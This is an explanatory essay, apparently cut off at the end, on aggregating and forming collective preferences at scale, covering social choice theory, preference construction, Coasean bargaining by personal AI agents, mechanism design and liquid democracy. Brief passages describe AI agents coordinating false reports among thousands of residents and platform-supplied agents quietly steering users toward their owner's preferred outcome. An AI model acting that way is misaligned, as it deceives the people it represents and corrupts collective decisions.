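# Aggregating the preferences of very large populations in real time, and forming collective preferences on new issues

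## What it means to aggregate preferences on a new issue

Preference aggregation combines many people's preferences into one collective choice. Its formal study, social choice theory, began with Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda in eighteenth-century France and grew into a large field after the economist Kenneth Arrow took it up in the mid-twentieth century. Decision research, which lies between psychology and economics, studies how people form preferences and what happens when someone asks about them. Proposals to continuously collect the preferences of millions of people on new questions draw on both fields. They require a way to combine those preferences, and they assume that people have preferences on these questions to report.

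Suppose a city of a million people must decide this month whether companies may deliver parcels by drone. The council has proposed three options: ban the drones, permit them with limits, or permit them freely. Few residents have seen a delivery drone. Every resident can use a city app to vote, change their vote and watch the running total.

### Rankings, rules and a cycle

A resident who puts the ban first, limits second and free permission last has a preference ordering, a ranking of the options from best to worst. An ordering must be complete, meaning that for any two options, the resident either prefers one or finds them equally good. It must also be transitive, so a resident who prefers the ban to limits, and limits to free permission, also prefers the ban to free permission. An ordering doesn't show how strong the preferences are, so a parent who dreads the noise and a neighbour who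 mildly dislikes it may have the same one.

The profile is the full list of everyone's orderings, which in this city has a million entries. An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns a profile into a collective choice or ranking. Elicitation is any way of getting people to state or show a preference. Examples include ballots, survey questions, interviews and prices, such as the smallest payment for which a household would accept flights over its garden.

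Different rules can pick different winners from one profile. Suppose the million orderings fall into three blocs:

| Residents | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | ban | limits | free |
| 350,000 | free | limits | ban |
| 250,000 | limits | free | ban |

Plurality rule, which counts first choices only, selects the ban, although 600,000 residents rank it last. In head-to-head votes, limits would beat the ban by 600,000 to 400,000 and free permission by 650,000 to 350,000. That makes limits the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. (The definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* is slightly looser and also admits an option that only ties.)

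Some profiles have no Condorcet winner, as an example with three voters shows. A nurse who sleeps by day prefers the ban, then limits, then free permission. A shopkeeper prefers limits, then free permission, and ranks the ban last because he fears it would send his customers to the next town. An engineer prefers free permission, then the ban, and ranks limits last because she thinks a restricted service would still be noisy but not very useful.

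| Resident | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | ban | limits | free |
| Shopkeeper | limits | free | ban |
| Engineer | free | ban | limits |

The nurse and the engineer prefer the ban to limits. The nurse and the shopkeeper prefer limits to free permission. The shopkeeper and the engineer prefer free permission to the ban. These two-to-one majorities form a majority cycle. Whichever option the council picks, two of the three residents prefer the same alternative, even though each resident's preferences are reasonable. The same thing happens if each resident stands for a bloc of the city, as long as each bloc has less than half the votes.

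The engineer's ranking makes the cycle possible. The three options can be ordered from strict to permissive. Preferences are called single-peaked if each person likes options less the further they are from that person's favourite. If everyone's preferences were single-peaked along this order, majority preferences could not form a cycle.

### Finding out, combining, forming

To decide about the drones, the city has to find out what each resident prefers and combine the answers. A resident who has no preference yet has to form one first, in response to an argument with a neighbour, a trial flight over the street, or perhaps only the wording of the question on the screen.

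Each of these tasks can fail on its own. The engineer may give a false ranking to defeat the compromise, and the remedy is a ballot that leaves her less to gain by doing so. Even if every ranking is sincere, the rule may pick the option that 600,000 people put last, and then the city needs a different rule. The resident who has never thought about drones taps the first box. A better app or rule will not solve this, because she has no ranking to report (formally, her preferences are incomplete).

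In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier imagines software agents that represent citizens "instantly aggregating or constructing preferences on emerging issues". These are different tasks, though they are easy to confuse. Aggregating preferences is largely computation, which machines could plausibly do in seconds. But if the agents construct a preference, it is fair to ask whose preference it is.

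Classical theory deals only with how to combine preferences. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), Arrow looked for a procedure that leads from "a set of known individual tastes" to a social decision, and he assumed that each member of the community has a definite ordering of every conceivable state of society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) adds that his problem arises only after somebody has fixed the options and the people, but before anyone has gathered information about what those people prefer. The rule must work for whatever preferences people turn out to have, and the theory assumes that they will have preferences about the options.

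In a passage reproduced on the quotation site Quotewise, Arrow treats individual values as data that the decision process cannot alter, and concedes that several economists had called this unrealistic. He adds that if the method of choice does affect people's values, it becomes much harder to say what makes one method preferable to another. The drone vote has this problem. If a ballot with three boxes and a ballot with a sliding scale lead residents to form different preferences, the city cannot choose between the ballots by asking which better reflects what residents wanted beforehand.

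### Revelation and construction

Preference revelation means uncovering a preference that a person held before being asked, while preference construction means the person forms a preference while being asked, from whatever considerations are in mind at the time. In *The construction of preference*, the psychologist Paul Slovic (1995) described construction as a main theme of the previous two decades of decision research.

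A resident who already has a preference and one who forms it when asked may both read the question, think for a few seconds and tap "permit with limits". Telling the two cases apart takes a second question, which Slovic explains by comparing preferences to weights. To learn which of two objects is heavier, one can put them on the two sides of a pan balance or put each in turn on a sliding scale. Both methods give the same order because the objects already had their weights. Decision researchers apply the same requirement to preferences and call it procedure invariance, meaning that equivalent methods of elicitation should put the options in the same order.

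The city could ask a random half of its residents to choose between a ban and a limited service that would save each household $60 a year, and ask the other half to write down the saving that would make the limited service exactly as good as a ban. Anyone who writes less than $60 should favour the limited service, and anyone who writes more should favour the ban, so the written figures imply a vote. Suppose 60% of the first group choose the ban, but the second group's figures imply that only 20% would. Chance cannot explain a gap that size between two large random groups, so at least one of the questions did not simply uncover a preference that residents already had. Slovic describes an even wider gap in a road-safety problem, where 67% of respondents chose the program that saved more lives at a higher cost per life, against 4% when researchers inferred the choice from figures that other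 respondents had filled in.

The two questions in this test must be equivalent. If only one of them mentions noise levels, a different answer may just mean that people have learned something. Matching answers are weak evidence that the questions revealed an existing preference, since both questions can lead people to construct the same answer. If the answers differ, the test does not show which question caused the error, and Slovic warns against assuming that the choice shows the "true" preference and only the price is wrong. A person whose existing preferences are circular could also answer both questions faithfully and still seem to contradict herself. She has no preference ordering in the sense defined above, however, so this exception does not support the assumption that aggregation rules make.

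A harder problem is telling whether people construct a preference when asked or already have one that is measured badly. Slovic illustrates the possibilities with a joke about three baseball umpires, borrowed from Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler. The first umpire calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Applied to values, the first view treats a preference like a body temperature, which exists and which people report as best they can, possibly with bias. The second treats it like the multiplication table, which people simply know. On the third view, people construct the preference when they are asked. Conflicting answers from the two halves of the city would count against the second view. They would not by themselves decide between the first and the third, because two poor thermometers can also disagree about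 the same patient's temperature.

Other considerations, including familiarity, have to settle that. Slovic applies the constructive account to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, which fairly describes drones for most people in this city.

### What "real time" and "emerging" add

Real-time aggregation means combining preferences as they arrive and updating the collective result continuously, instead of at fixed elections. Krier hopes policy could then follow "the evolving will of the people" rather than the "frozen snapshot" an election leaves. Most voting theory concerns such snapshots. Ghasemi, Seddighin and Seddighin (2026) point out in *Distortion in Online Voting* that it assumes the candidates and all the voters' preferences are known in advance, whereas online both voters and options may appear gradually. In their own model, all the voters are present from the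 start and only the options arrive over time, one by one. An option cannot return once it has been rejected.

In the drone vote, both votes and options arrive over time. A lead of 2,000 votes on the third day is easier to overturn than the same lead on the last evening. *Optimal Dynamic Majority-Quorum Rules* (2026) lets the lead needed to end a vote depend on how many people have voted and how much time remains. In the second week, a hospital proposes permitting only medical deliveries, an option missing from the rankings of everyone who voted in the first week. *Interactive Democracy* (Brill, 2018) describes online platforms on which any participant who dislikes the existing options can add another.

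Opinions also change. A resident who voted for free permission hears a trial flight at six in the morning and switches to the ban. The running total does not show how many residents have switched. If support for the ban falls from 55% to 48% between the tenth day and the twentieth, residents may have changed their minds, or later voters may have held different views from early ones all along. Formal theory does not yet fully cover such changes. In liquid democracy, people either vote themselves or pass their vote to a delegate, and they can revoke or reassign that delegation. Yet *Modeling Liquid Democracy* (Grossi, Nitsche and Papasotiropoulos, 2026) still lists models that go beyond one-time votes, and the study of how delegation changes over time, as future work.

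An emerging issue is a question so new that most people have not considered it and the options are not yet settled. Dealing with new issues is a separate problem from aggregating preferences quickly. A city could hold a continuous vote on Sunday shopping, which residents have had views on for years, or a single referendum on a newer issue such as drones.

Unsettled options cause a separate problem, even among people who have thought hard about the issue. "Permit with limits" could mean many different policies until someone writes the limits. The nurse may picture no flights before noon, while the shopkeeper pictures a cap on the number of operators. Both tap the same box, so the rule combines rankings of different things. Brill includes selecting issues and generating options among the decisions that a platform's designers must make, along with how to arrange discussion, format the ballot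 and count the votes. Arrow's framework takes the options as given, but on an emerging issue, whoever drafts them has already made a good part of the decision.

### Three views

On the most optimistic view, people already have preferences, or values from which their preferences follow, and the task is to collect and combine them quickly and accurately enough. On a rival view, people form their preferences on a new issue as they answer questions about it, so how they are asked affects the result. On a third view, no collective preference exists apart from the rule that produces it. The political scientist William Riker drew a similar conclusion from Arrow's theorem, a proof that no rule for ranking three or more options satisfies a short list of plausible conditions.

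The first two views contradict each other about the individual resident. The third is about the city and is compatible with either of them. The nurse, the shopkeeper and the engineer all know exactly what they want, but for every option there is another that most of them prefer.

What the city should do depends on which view is right. If errors in individual answers are independent, they may cancel out across a million votes, but a million people who have all read the same slanted question will repeat the same mistake. Deciding on the tenth day instead of the thirtieth does little harm if residents had preferences from the start, but may do a good deal of harm if they are still forming them. The views also differ on the resident who first heard of the scheme this morning and answers a poll about it at noon. She may have expressed a preference, or she may have produced a non-attitude, an answer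 from someone who has no opinion on the question. A weekend of organised discussion might help her find out what she wanted all along, or it might lead her to want something new. Whether preferences are easier to combine after discussion is a separate question. Most of the million will probably never open the app. Software could answer for them based on their habits and past votes, but its prediction of what an absent resident prefers can be correct only if she has a preference.

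## The view that preferences exist and can be collected continuously

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed inferring people's preferences from their choices, without asking about them. If a household buys basket A when it could also afford basket B, it reveals a preference for A. This can be tested, because the same household should not later buy B when it can still afford A. A resident who pays $4 for a drone to bring her medicine in ten minutes, when a van would bring it free by evening, shows that the speed is worth at least $4 to her, whatever she might say in a survey. People make such choices every day, so on this view evidence of their preferences builds up continuously and only needs to be gathered.

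Friedrich Hayek explained in 1945 why a central office would be bad at gathering the knowledge it needs for planning. Much of that knowledge concerns particular times and places, and only the people on the spot have it. A nurse, for example, knows which mornings she sleeps after a night shift, but a local council would not think to ask. Prices let people act on such knowledge without sending it to a central office. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and buyers use less of it, though hardly any of them know whether a mine has closed or a new use for tin has appeared.

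Ronald Coase applied similar reasoning in 1960 to disputes in which one party profits from something that bothers another. Suppose a drone company would earn $80 a month by flying over the nurse's house, and she would accept the flights for $50. If the law permits the flights, she will not offer the company enough to stop them. If the law gives her a right to quiet, the company can pay her $65, leaving each of them $15 better off than without the flights. The drones fly in both cases, and the law affects only whether the company pays her. If quiet were worth $100 a month to her, the drones would stay away under either law.

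That last claim needs a condition. In the version of the Coase theorem that Medema (2020) defends, rational people who can bargain at no cost reach an efficient allocation whoever starts with the rights. They reach the same allocation in each case only under further assumptions, including that wealth does not limit how people express their subjective values. Suppose the nurse values quiet at $100 but has only $40 a month to spare. If she has a right to quiet, she turns down the company's $80 and the drones stay away. Without that right, she cannot match the $80, so the drones fly. She values quiet just as much in the second case, but she cannot afford to offer what it is worth to her.

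Bargaining among three or more parties is also not guaranteed to settle. Suppose any two of three households can approve a flight path and share a payment of $90. Two of them agree on $45 each. The household left out offers one of them $50 and keeps $40. The household now left out then makes a better offer of its own, and so on. This sequence resembles the majority cycle among the nurse, the shopkeeper and the engineer, except that the households trade money instead of votes. *The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges* (2025) describes an argument of this kind against the broad reading of the theorem, along with Coase's answer that such examples had not led him to modify his views.

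Coase thought that bargaining in practice involves transaction costs, the costs of finding the other parties, agreeing on terms and enforcing them. In *Postscript to Coase*, the economist David Friedman, a former colleague of Coase, recalls that he first read the 1960 paper as a guide to designing law. After rereading Coase's work, he concluded that Coase had meant the paper as a critique of economic theory that assumes away transaction costs. With a million residents under the flight paths, these costs have usually ruled out private deals and left the matter to the council.

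### Personal agents that bargain and vote

Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote his essay in a personal capacity, thinks software could remove most of these costs. Each person would have an agent that learns their preferences through conversation, adjustable settings and continued observation. It might learn that its owner tolerates loud music on Saturdays but not Sundays, or would share a car if the detour added less than ten minutes. It would pass these preferences to millions of other agents as needed.

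His main example is a diesel truck approaching a street where a child has asthma. The family's agent quotes a high price for entry, and the truck's agent compares it with the cost of another route. If a neighbour in labour needs to reach the hospital, the agents along her route lower their prices to let her through. In the drone city, the nurse's agent could quote a high price before noon and a low one afterwards. Unlike a ranking, such a system would register how strongly people feel, and its prices would change as soon as people's circumstances did.

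A public research funder has taken up the idea. *Scaling Trust* (2026), the plan for a programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), borrows Krier's pollution fee and observes that nobody today would draft a contract over two pence worth of pollution. The programme will pay for tools that let agents negotiate securely and verify each other's commitments. The plan leaves industry to keep agents in line with their users' preferences, arguing that the two problems can be worked on separately. Success would therefore show that agents can make and keep bargains, but not that those bargains reflect what their users want.

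Before the bargaining can start, somebody must decide whether the company has a right to fly or the resident has a right to quiet. Krier accepts this and calls it a constitutional choice. He would start with the rights that courts and legislatures have already defined and leave changes to democratic politics. In *Seb Krier on AGI, the Coasean Singularity, and EDM*, an episode of the podcast Justified Posteriors, he suggested that an 11 p.m. noise curfew could determine who pays. People who want quiet would pay for it before 11, and people who want to make noise would pay after that.

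Bargaining between agents works less well when the rights involved are not settled. When one of the hosts asked about an office neighbour who smells, Krier called the question "highly political" and said he leaned towards the neighbour's freedom. New issues often start out this way. If the law is unclear on whether residents can refuse parcel flights over their gardens, the city needs a vote on that before agents can bargain over the flights, and the vote will include residents who have hardly thought about drones.

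Who holds a right at the start may also change how much people value it. Krier mentions the endowment effect, people's tendency to demand far more for giving up a right than they would pay to acquire it. A resident might ask $90 to give up a quiet morning but offer only $30 to obtain one, even if she could easily afford more. Krier leaves open whether agents should correct such gaps or represent them faithfully. The choice matters for the view that agents report existing preferences, because an agent that corrects the gap has to decide what her quiet morning is really worth.

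A more familiar objection is that if willingness to pay decides where drones fly, they will tend to fly over people who need the money. Krier gives the example of a poor farmer who sells pollution rights cheaply to a factory because he needs cash now. Krier proposes that agents bargain with money over commercial matters such as delivery routes, while each person's vote would count equally on community values such as the character of a neighbourhood. Public vouchers, modelled on Sweden's school vouchers, would pay for agents for people who cannot afford them. Governments could also give everyone a basic allocation of computing credits or "agent wealth" to spend as they choose.

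Vouchers would give the farmer a competent negotiator, but he would still need the cash. His negotiator might also be worse than other people's. Krier recalls a trial at Anthropic in which employees with more capable agents got better deals. A general allocation of spending power goes further because it changes what people can bid, though its effect depends on its size relative to existing differences in wealth. Equal votes remove wealth from the count, but they also remove the prices that showed how strongly each person felt, and the city must again choose an aggregation rule. Somebody must also decide whether to treat drones as a delivery route or a matter of neighbourhood character.

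### When stating a preference costs nothing

Some of the effort that agents would save people is useful. A reader commenting on the Cosmos Institute's website, where Krier's essay appeared, pointed out that taking trouble over something is a sign of caring about it. A council can infer that a resident who gives up an evening to speak at a hearing on drones probably cares more than one who ticks a box. If every resident's agent files a well-written objection without any effort from the resident, the council can no longer pick out the people who mind most.

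Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect agents to make preferences easier to elicit, which would make practical some market designs that were previously too demanding. They also describe how an action loses its value as a signal when it becomes easy. Job applicants who can send tailored letters with almost no effort may flood employers, who then find it harder to pick the right candidate. Platforms may respond by charging for each post or application. A charge would restore the signal, but it would measure wealth as well as conviction, because $5 is a bigger sacrifice for some residents than for others.

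A tool that helps each user can still harm all of them once everyone has it, if it generates too many requests. The newsletter Strange Loop Canon's *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons* reports a simulated market in which customers look for tradespeople. Agents that read a customer's free-text description produced better matches than standard forms. But when every customer had an agent, requests to tradespeople rose fivefold, the share that got a response fell from 48% to 2%, and net welfare dropped by 88%. Adding prices recovered most of the loss. These figures depend on the simulation's assumptions and describe a market for services, so they do not predict what would happen in a city vote.

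The danger is greater for bargaining than for voting. A million residents who each send one report to a central tally produce a million messages, but if every pair had to negotiate, there would be about 500 billion negotiations. Krier suggests that higher-level agents could combine preferences by neighbourhood or city, which would cut the number sharply, but those agents would still need a rule for combining those preferences.

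Krier also expects agents to settle on stable arrangements, because constant renegotiation would be expensive even for very capable machines. In practice, the three households with $90 to share would stop making counter-offers partly because haggling is tiresome. If haggling took no effort, their agents could go on indefinitely, so Krier's answer relies on some of the transaction costs that his proposal is meant to remove.

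### Why honest reports need a mechanism

So far the agents have reported their owners' preferences truthfully. Whether they have reason to do so depends on the mechanism, meaning the rules for what people can report, what the city then does and who pays.

Voting rules can give people reasons to lie about their preferences. In the previous section's profile of a million residents, the ban wins under plurality rule with 400,000 first choices. The 350,000 residents who most want free permission rank the ban last. If they all claim to put limits first, limits win with 600,000 votes, which they prefer to the ban. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that changing the voting rule cannot fully solve this problem. If a rule picks a single winner from every possible profile and at least three options can win, then either some voter can sometimes gain by misreporting a preference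 ordering, or the rule is a dictatorship, in which one particular person's favourite among the options that can win always wins.

The theorem concerns a single voter, whose ballot rarely changes the result in a city of a million. How much large numbers weaken the problem is a separate question. But personal agents could arrange for 350,000 people to switch their ballots together.

The revelation principle limits what can be gained by replacing a ballot with a more elaborate procedure, such as a negotiation or a process with several rounds. If people play any mechanism in a way that none of them could improve on alone, another mechanism can produce the same result by asking them for their preferences and making honesty a best response to the honesty of others. For example, a clerk could ask each resident what she wants and then play the original game for her in the way that suits her best.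 A resident who lied would only make the clerk play badly on her behalf.

The same argument works for mechanisms in which each person has a strategy that is best whatever the others do. A designer who wants that guarantee can therefore consider only mechanisms in which people report their preferences honestly, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers elaborate voting procedures as well as simple ballots. Krier's agents resemble the clerk, but they can make honesty safe only under suitable rules.

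One solution is to restrict the preferences that people may have. Osborne (2025), in *Collective choice with privately-known preferences*, finds that a mechanism can respond sensibly to preferences that only their owners know if every profile regarded as possible has a Condorcet winner, and that it generally cannot otherwise. If all residents had single-peaked preferences on a scale from strict to permissive, the city could safely choose the Condorcet winner. But the engineer ranks the compromise last, so the city no longer has that assurance. On a new issue, it may not know in advance how many people think as she does.

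Another solution is to use payments, because the designer can assume that everybody prefers to pay less. The best-known example is the pivot mechanism, which Edward Clarke published in 1971. Each person reports what a project is worth to them, and the city goes ahead if the total is positive. Anyone whose report changes the decision pays the net loss that the change imposes on the others.

Suppose the project is a drone landing pad for one street. The shopkeeper values it at $30, the engineer at $20 and the nurse at −$40. The total is $10, so the city builds it.

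| Resident | Reported value | Total for the other two | Decision without this resident | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopkeeper | +30 | −20 | do not build | 20 |
| Engineer | +20 | −10 | do not build | 10 |
| Nurse | −40 | +50 | build | 0 |

The shopkeeper values the pad at $30 and pays $20. Claiming a value of $100 would not change his payment, which depends only on the other two reports. If he claimed less than $20, he would lose the pad and his net gain of $10. The nurse could stop the project only by reporting a loss of more than $50, and she would then owe $50 to avoid a harm she values at $40. Nobody does better by lying, whatever the others report, so the mechanism is incentive-compatible in a strong sense.

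The city now holds $30. Returning it seems fair but can give residents a reason to misreport their values. Suppose the city announces in advance that it will split the money equally, so that honest reports bring each resident $10. If the nurse reports −$49 instead of −$40, the total is still positive, at $1, so the city still builds the pad. But the shopkeeper now owes $29 and the engineer $19, which raises the nurse's third of the proceeds from $10 to $16. Giving her the whole sum as compensation would give her an even stronger reason to exaggerate. A refund avoids this problem only if no resident can affect their own share of it, and Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in the 1970s that no such scheme can return exactly the full amount for every possible set of values.

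The pad is worth $10 in total to the three residents, so if the $30 leaves the street, they are together $20 worse off than if nobody had proposed it. In a large city few people change the outcome, so the payments are usually small, but the mechanism still gives the nurse nothing for her lost sleep. It is also open to collusion. If the shopkeeper and the engineer both claim that the pad is worth $100, the city would still build it if either report were left out, so neither of them pays anything. Krier hopes that the agents of 10,000 residents could form a bargaining coalition in a nanosecond to stand up to a polluter, but the same ability would let them coordinate false reports.

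Krier wants both honest reports and compensation for the people who bear the nuisance, which is harder to achieve. He imagines a bargaining club in which homeowners privately enter the lowest sum they would accept from a developer. Software turns these sums into one take-it-or-leave-it offer, and everyone receives the same price. He argues that homeowners who overstate their figure cannot raise the payment and may prevent the deal.

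That depends on how the club sets the price, which he does not specify. Suppose three owners would accept $10,000, $20,000 and $30,000, and the club asks the developer to pay each of them the highest figure. The owner who would accept $30,000 can enter $40,000 and, if the developer still agrees, receive $10,000 more. His argument holds if the developer names a price and the owners' figures determine only whether they accept it. To deter owners from holding out for absurd sums, Krier proposes a recurring fee proportional to the price claimed. At 2% a year, a claim of $10,000 costs $200 annually. The fee discourages bluffing, but owners whose high figures are sincere also pay it, and it is hardest on those with the least money.

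Even a dispute between two people can be difficult. *Two Questions When Solving Coasean Disputes Between Parties with Private Information* (Dale, Ellermeyer and Schwartz, 2026) begins with a couple who could not agree who should keep their dog, Tucker. In November 2025 a Delaware judge ordered an auction in which the winner would get the dog and the loser would get the money. If the bidding is open, a partner who cares little for the dog has a reason to keep bidding in the hope that the other will go higher.

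In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, and neither can be sure that a trade is worthwhile, no voluntary mechanism without an outside subsidy can guarantee every worthwhile trade. The obstacle is private information, which faster negotiation does not remove. ARIA sees an advantage in agents that can inspect each other's code and make binding commitments, which might help. But the code can contain only what the owner has told the agent or let it observe, and an owner who expects an inspection has a reason to mislead her own agent.

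### Delegating votes

Krier imagines a continuous liquid democracy for decisions that call for equal votes. People could choose a different delegate for each subject. The nurse might give her vote on drones to a friend who works in air-traffic control and her vote on taxes to her brother, while voting on hospitals herself. If the friend backs free permission, she can take her vote back the same evening. In most versions of liquid democracy, delegates can pass on the votes they hold, so the friend's own delegate might cast the nurse's vote.

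Delegation suits the view that preferences already exist. The nurse may know how much sleep she wants but not which altitude limit would protect it. Delegation lets her leave the technical question to somebody who shares her aim. It also saves her from attending to every decision, which continuous voting would otherwise require.

Delegation may concentrate votes among a few people, however. In *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (2015), Christoph Kling and colleagues studied the platform on which members of Germany's Pirate Party could delegate votes in this way. Some members received enough delegations to have considerable theoretical power, but they often voted with the majority and did not use their full power to change results. Kling and colleagues took this as a sign that these members helped to stabilise the system. This finding, from one party over a few years, is less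 reassuring for votes in which a company has millions at stake and needs to win over only a few delegates.

Concentrating votes in a few delegates can do harm even when every delegate is honest and well informed. In *Liquid Democracy* (2018), Anson Kahng, Simon Mackenzie and Ariel Procaccia analysed decisions with one correct answer, in which people delegate only to others who know more than they do. They proved that if people choose delegates by looking only at their own acquaintances, no delegation rule is guaranteed to do at least as well as direct voting in every case and better in some. If 101 people vote independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If they all delegate to one expert who is right 70% of the time, the group is right only 70% of the time. The result applies more to factual questions, such as whether an altitude limit would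 reduce noise, than to how much residents should mind the noise.

Personal agents could produce a less visible kind of concentration, in which a million residents each have their own agent but a few companies supply them all. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that users bring with them from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its visitors. Lent agents are convenient and work well with the platform, but they may steer users towards outcomes that suit its owner. An agent built into the city's voting app would be a lent one, and residents could not easily see whether it steered them towards the council's preferred option.

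### Reporting a preference or supplying one

Krier's account is most convincing where an agent has plenty of evidence about its owner's preferences. It can learn how its owner feels about loud music from a few months of complaints and purchases. It would have less evidence about drones, because most residents have never lived under a flight path. Krier says agents would act on how a person's values generalise across situations, but he never explains how aggregating preferences on a new issue differs from constructing them.

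Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to help people discover their preferences. A house-hunter's assistant might notice that she keeps favouring homes with large windows near parks, and suggest that she cares about light and green space. They also note that an agent may fail to recover its owner's full preferences because she cannot state them completely or consistently, or because it misreads what she says. Both failures presuppose that she has full preferences to recover. The simulation in Strange Loop Canon makes the same assumption explicitly, by giving each customer fixed weights on six attributes before any agent asks about them. The agents remained useful when some randomness was added to those weights, but each customer still had preferences for an agent to recover.

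Suppose the nurse has complained twice about leaf blowers and paid extra three times for same-day medicine delivery. One agent gives more weight to the complaints and votes for the ban, while another gives more weight to the deliveries and votes for limits. If she already has a preference about drones, at least one of the agents has made a mistake, and asking her could reveal which. But if she has none, she may well agree with whichever agent explains its reasoning first.

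## The view that preferences on new issues are formed by being asked

If the nurse has no preference about drones, neither of her agents can be wrong about what she prefers. On the constructive view, people usually have no existing preference about important and unfamiliar choices.

### How a question can shape an answer

Slovic builds his argument largely on experiments with simple gambles. In one pair, the safer gamble offered an 11-in-12 chance of winning 12 chips, and the long shot offered a 2-in-12 chance of winning 79. People chose the two about equally often. But when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each gamble, 87% of those who had chosen the safer one set a higher price for the long shot. A later experiment found that circular preferences explained only 10% of such reversals, and that the rest came from a mismatch between choosing and pricing.

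Slovic gives two reasons for the mismatch. When people have to name a sum of money, they focus on the sums on offer, so the 79 chips weigh more in a price than in a choice. People who are choosing focus on whichever feature matters most, because it gives them an easy reason for their choice. A resident choosing between a ban and a limited service might therefore decide based on quiet alone. If she has to name the saving that would make up for the noise, she has to trade one against the other, and money counts for more.

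The psychologists John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson describe people as adaptive decision makers, who pick a way of deciding to suit the task. Weighing every feature of every option takes effort, so people under time pressure, or with many options to compare, tend to use shortcuts. Suppose a resident scores the three drone policies out of ten, and quiet matters most to her:

| Option | Quiet (weight 50%) | Speed (weight 30%) | Savings (weight 20%) | Weighted score |
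|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Limits | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6.1 |
| Free | 1 | 10 | 10 | 5.5 |

With the same scores and weights, she can pick any of the three options. If she weighs everything, she picks limits. If she is in a hurry and considers only quiet, she picks the ban. If she has just read about savings on the screen, she may first rule out the ban because it saves her nothing, then pick free permission, the faster of the other two.

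If she already has weights for speed and quiet, someone who believes in fixed preferences could reply that she really wants limits and that the two shortcuts are mistakes. But on a new issue she may never have considered how much quiet she would give up for speed. In that case, she has no weighted score that would show the shortcuts to be mistakes.

### Answers as samples of considerations

The political scientist John Zaller applied a similar idea to public opinion in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). He argued that people rarely have fixed attitudes on specific issues and instead construct "preference statements" as each question comes up. Dobrzynska and Blais (2005), in *The RAS Model*, call his receive-accept-sample (RAS) account the most influential theory of opinion formation.

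People first receive messages about an issue, and they receive more when the messages are intense and when they themselves follow politics closely. They then accept or reject each message. They tend to resist messages that conflict with their political leanings, but only if they know enough to notice the conflict. Each message they accept leaves a consideration, a reason that might lead them to favor one side of the issue. When they are asked about the issue, they sample the considerations that come to mind most easily, often because they thought about them recently, and average them into an answer.

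The sampling step explains why people contradict themselves between interviews. *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) describes a teacher who in May wanted more government spending because of a crisis in education, and in June wanted cuts because government was too big. The teacher showed no sign of doubt in either interview.

Their model also predicts how often people will repeat an answer. Suppose 80% of a resident's considerations favour allowing drones and 20% count against it. If she answers from the first one that comes to mind, she supports drones 80% of the time and gives the same answer in two separate interviews 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). If she draws three considerations and follows the majority, she supports drones about 90% of the time and gives the same answer twice about 81% of the time. People who have thought more about an issue should therefore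 give steadier answers, as long as more considerations come to mind when they are asked.

The averaging step is less certain than the rest of the model. In an earlier paper, *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response* (1987), Zaller and Feldman thought the idea that people answer from a single dominant consideration fitted their evidence better than the idea that they average many, though they did not consider the evidence conclusive. Zaller's chapter *How citizens acquire information and convert it into public opinion* presents the whole model as a plausible approximation. The argument about new issues depends only on the sampling step, because a question can change which considerations come to mind whether people then use one of them or several.

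### Two models of the same answer

The optimistic view from the previous section amounts to a simple model:

answer = fixed preference + independent error

The political scientist Christopher Achen defended a version of this in 1975. He argued that people have stable attitudes and that vague survey questions make their answers fluctuate. The constructive model replaces the fixed preference with a process:

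answer = a function of the considerations sampled, given the frame, the order of the questions and the set of options

| | Fixed preference plus error | Sampled considerations |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the same question again | answers vary around a stable average | answers vary around a stable average |
| Asking an equivalent question | the average stays the same | the average may move |
| Asking more people | the result approaches the average preference | the result approaches the average answer to that question |

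Asking the same question repeatedly cannot show which of the two models is right. To a pollster, the resident with the 80–20 mix would look like someone who has a firm attitude but reports it with some random error. Zaller and Feldman point out that their own model also predicts this pattern, which researchers who favour the error model have repeatedly found. Comparing answers to equivalent questions with different wording is a better test, because a change of wording should not push independent errors in the same direction.

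Suppose the city asks half its residents whether it should allow delivery drones and the other half whether it should forbid them. In the first group, 48% say it should allow them, while in the second, 56% say it should not forbid them. The sampling model can produce this gap even if all residents are identical. Say each has 12 reasons for drones and 13 against, and answers from whichever one comes to mind. If all 25 reasons are equally likely to come to mind, 12 in 25 residents, or 48%, support drones. If the word "forbid" reminds people of meddling councils and makes each of the 12 favourable reasons 38% more likely to come to mind relative to each unfavourable one, support rises to 56% without anyone learning anything or changing their mind.

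Large numbers make this problem more serious because they remove chance as the other source of doubt. With 1,000 independent answers split about evenly, the standard error, or typical error due to chance, is about 1.6 percentage points. With a million it is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,000,000), or 0.05 points. An eight-point gap could be due to chance in a poll that divided 1,000 people between the two wordings, but not in one that divided a million. Asking ten million would only measure both figures more precisely. The council would still find a majority for or against drones depending on which question it printed.

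Wording does not always have this effect. Zaller (1990) tried different frames on four issue areas in *Experimental Tests of the Question-Answering Model of the Mass Survey Response*, and the pattern of support changed in two of them. A city cannot tell in advance whether wording will matter on a given issue, but it can find out by giving different wordings to random groups.

### When errors cancel

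In *The Rational Public* (1992), the political scientists Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro argued that collective opinion can be stable and sensible even though individual answers fluctuate. Some people err in one direction and others in the opposite direction, so their mistakes largely cancel across a large population.

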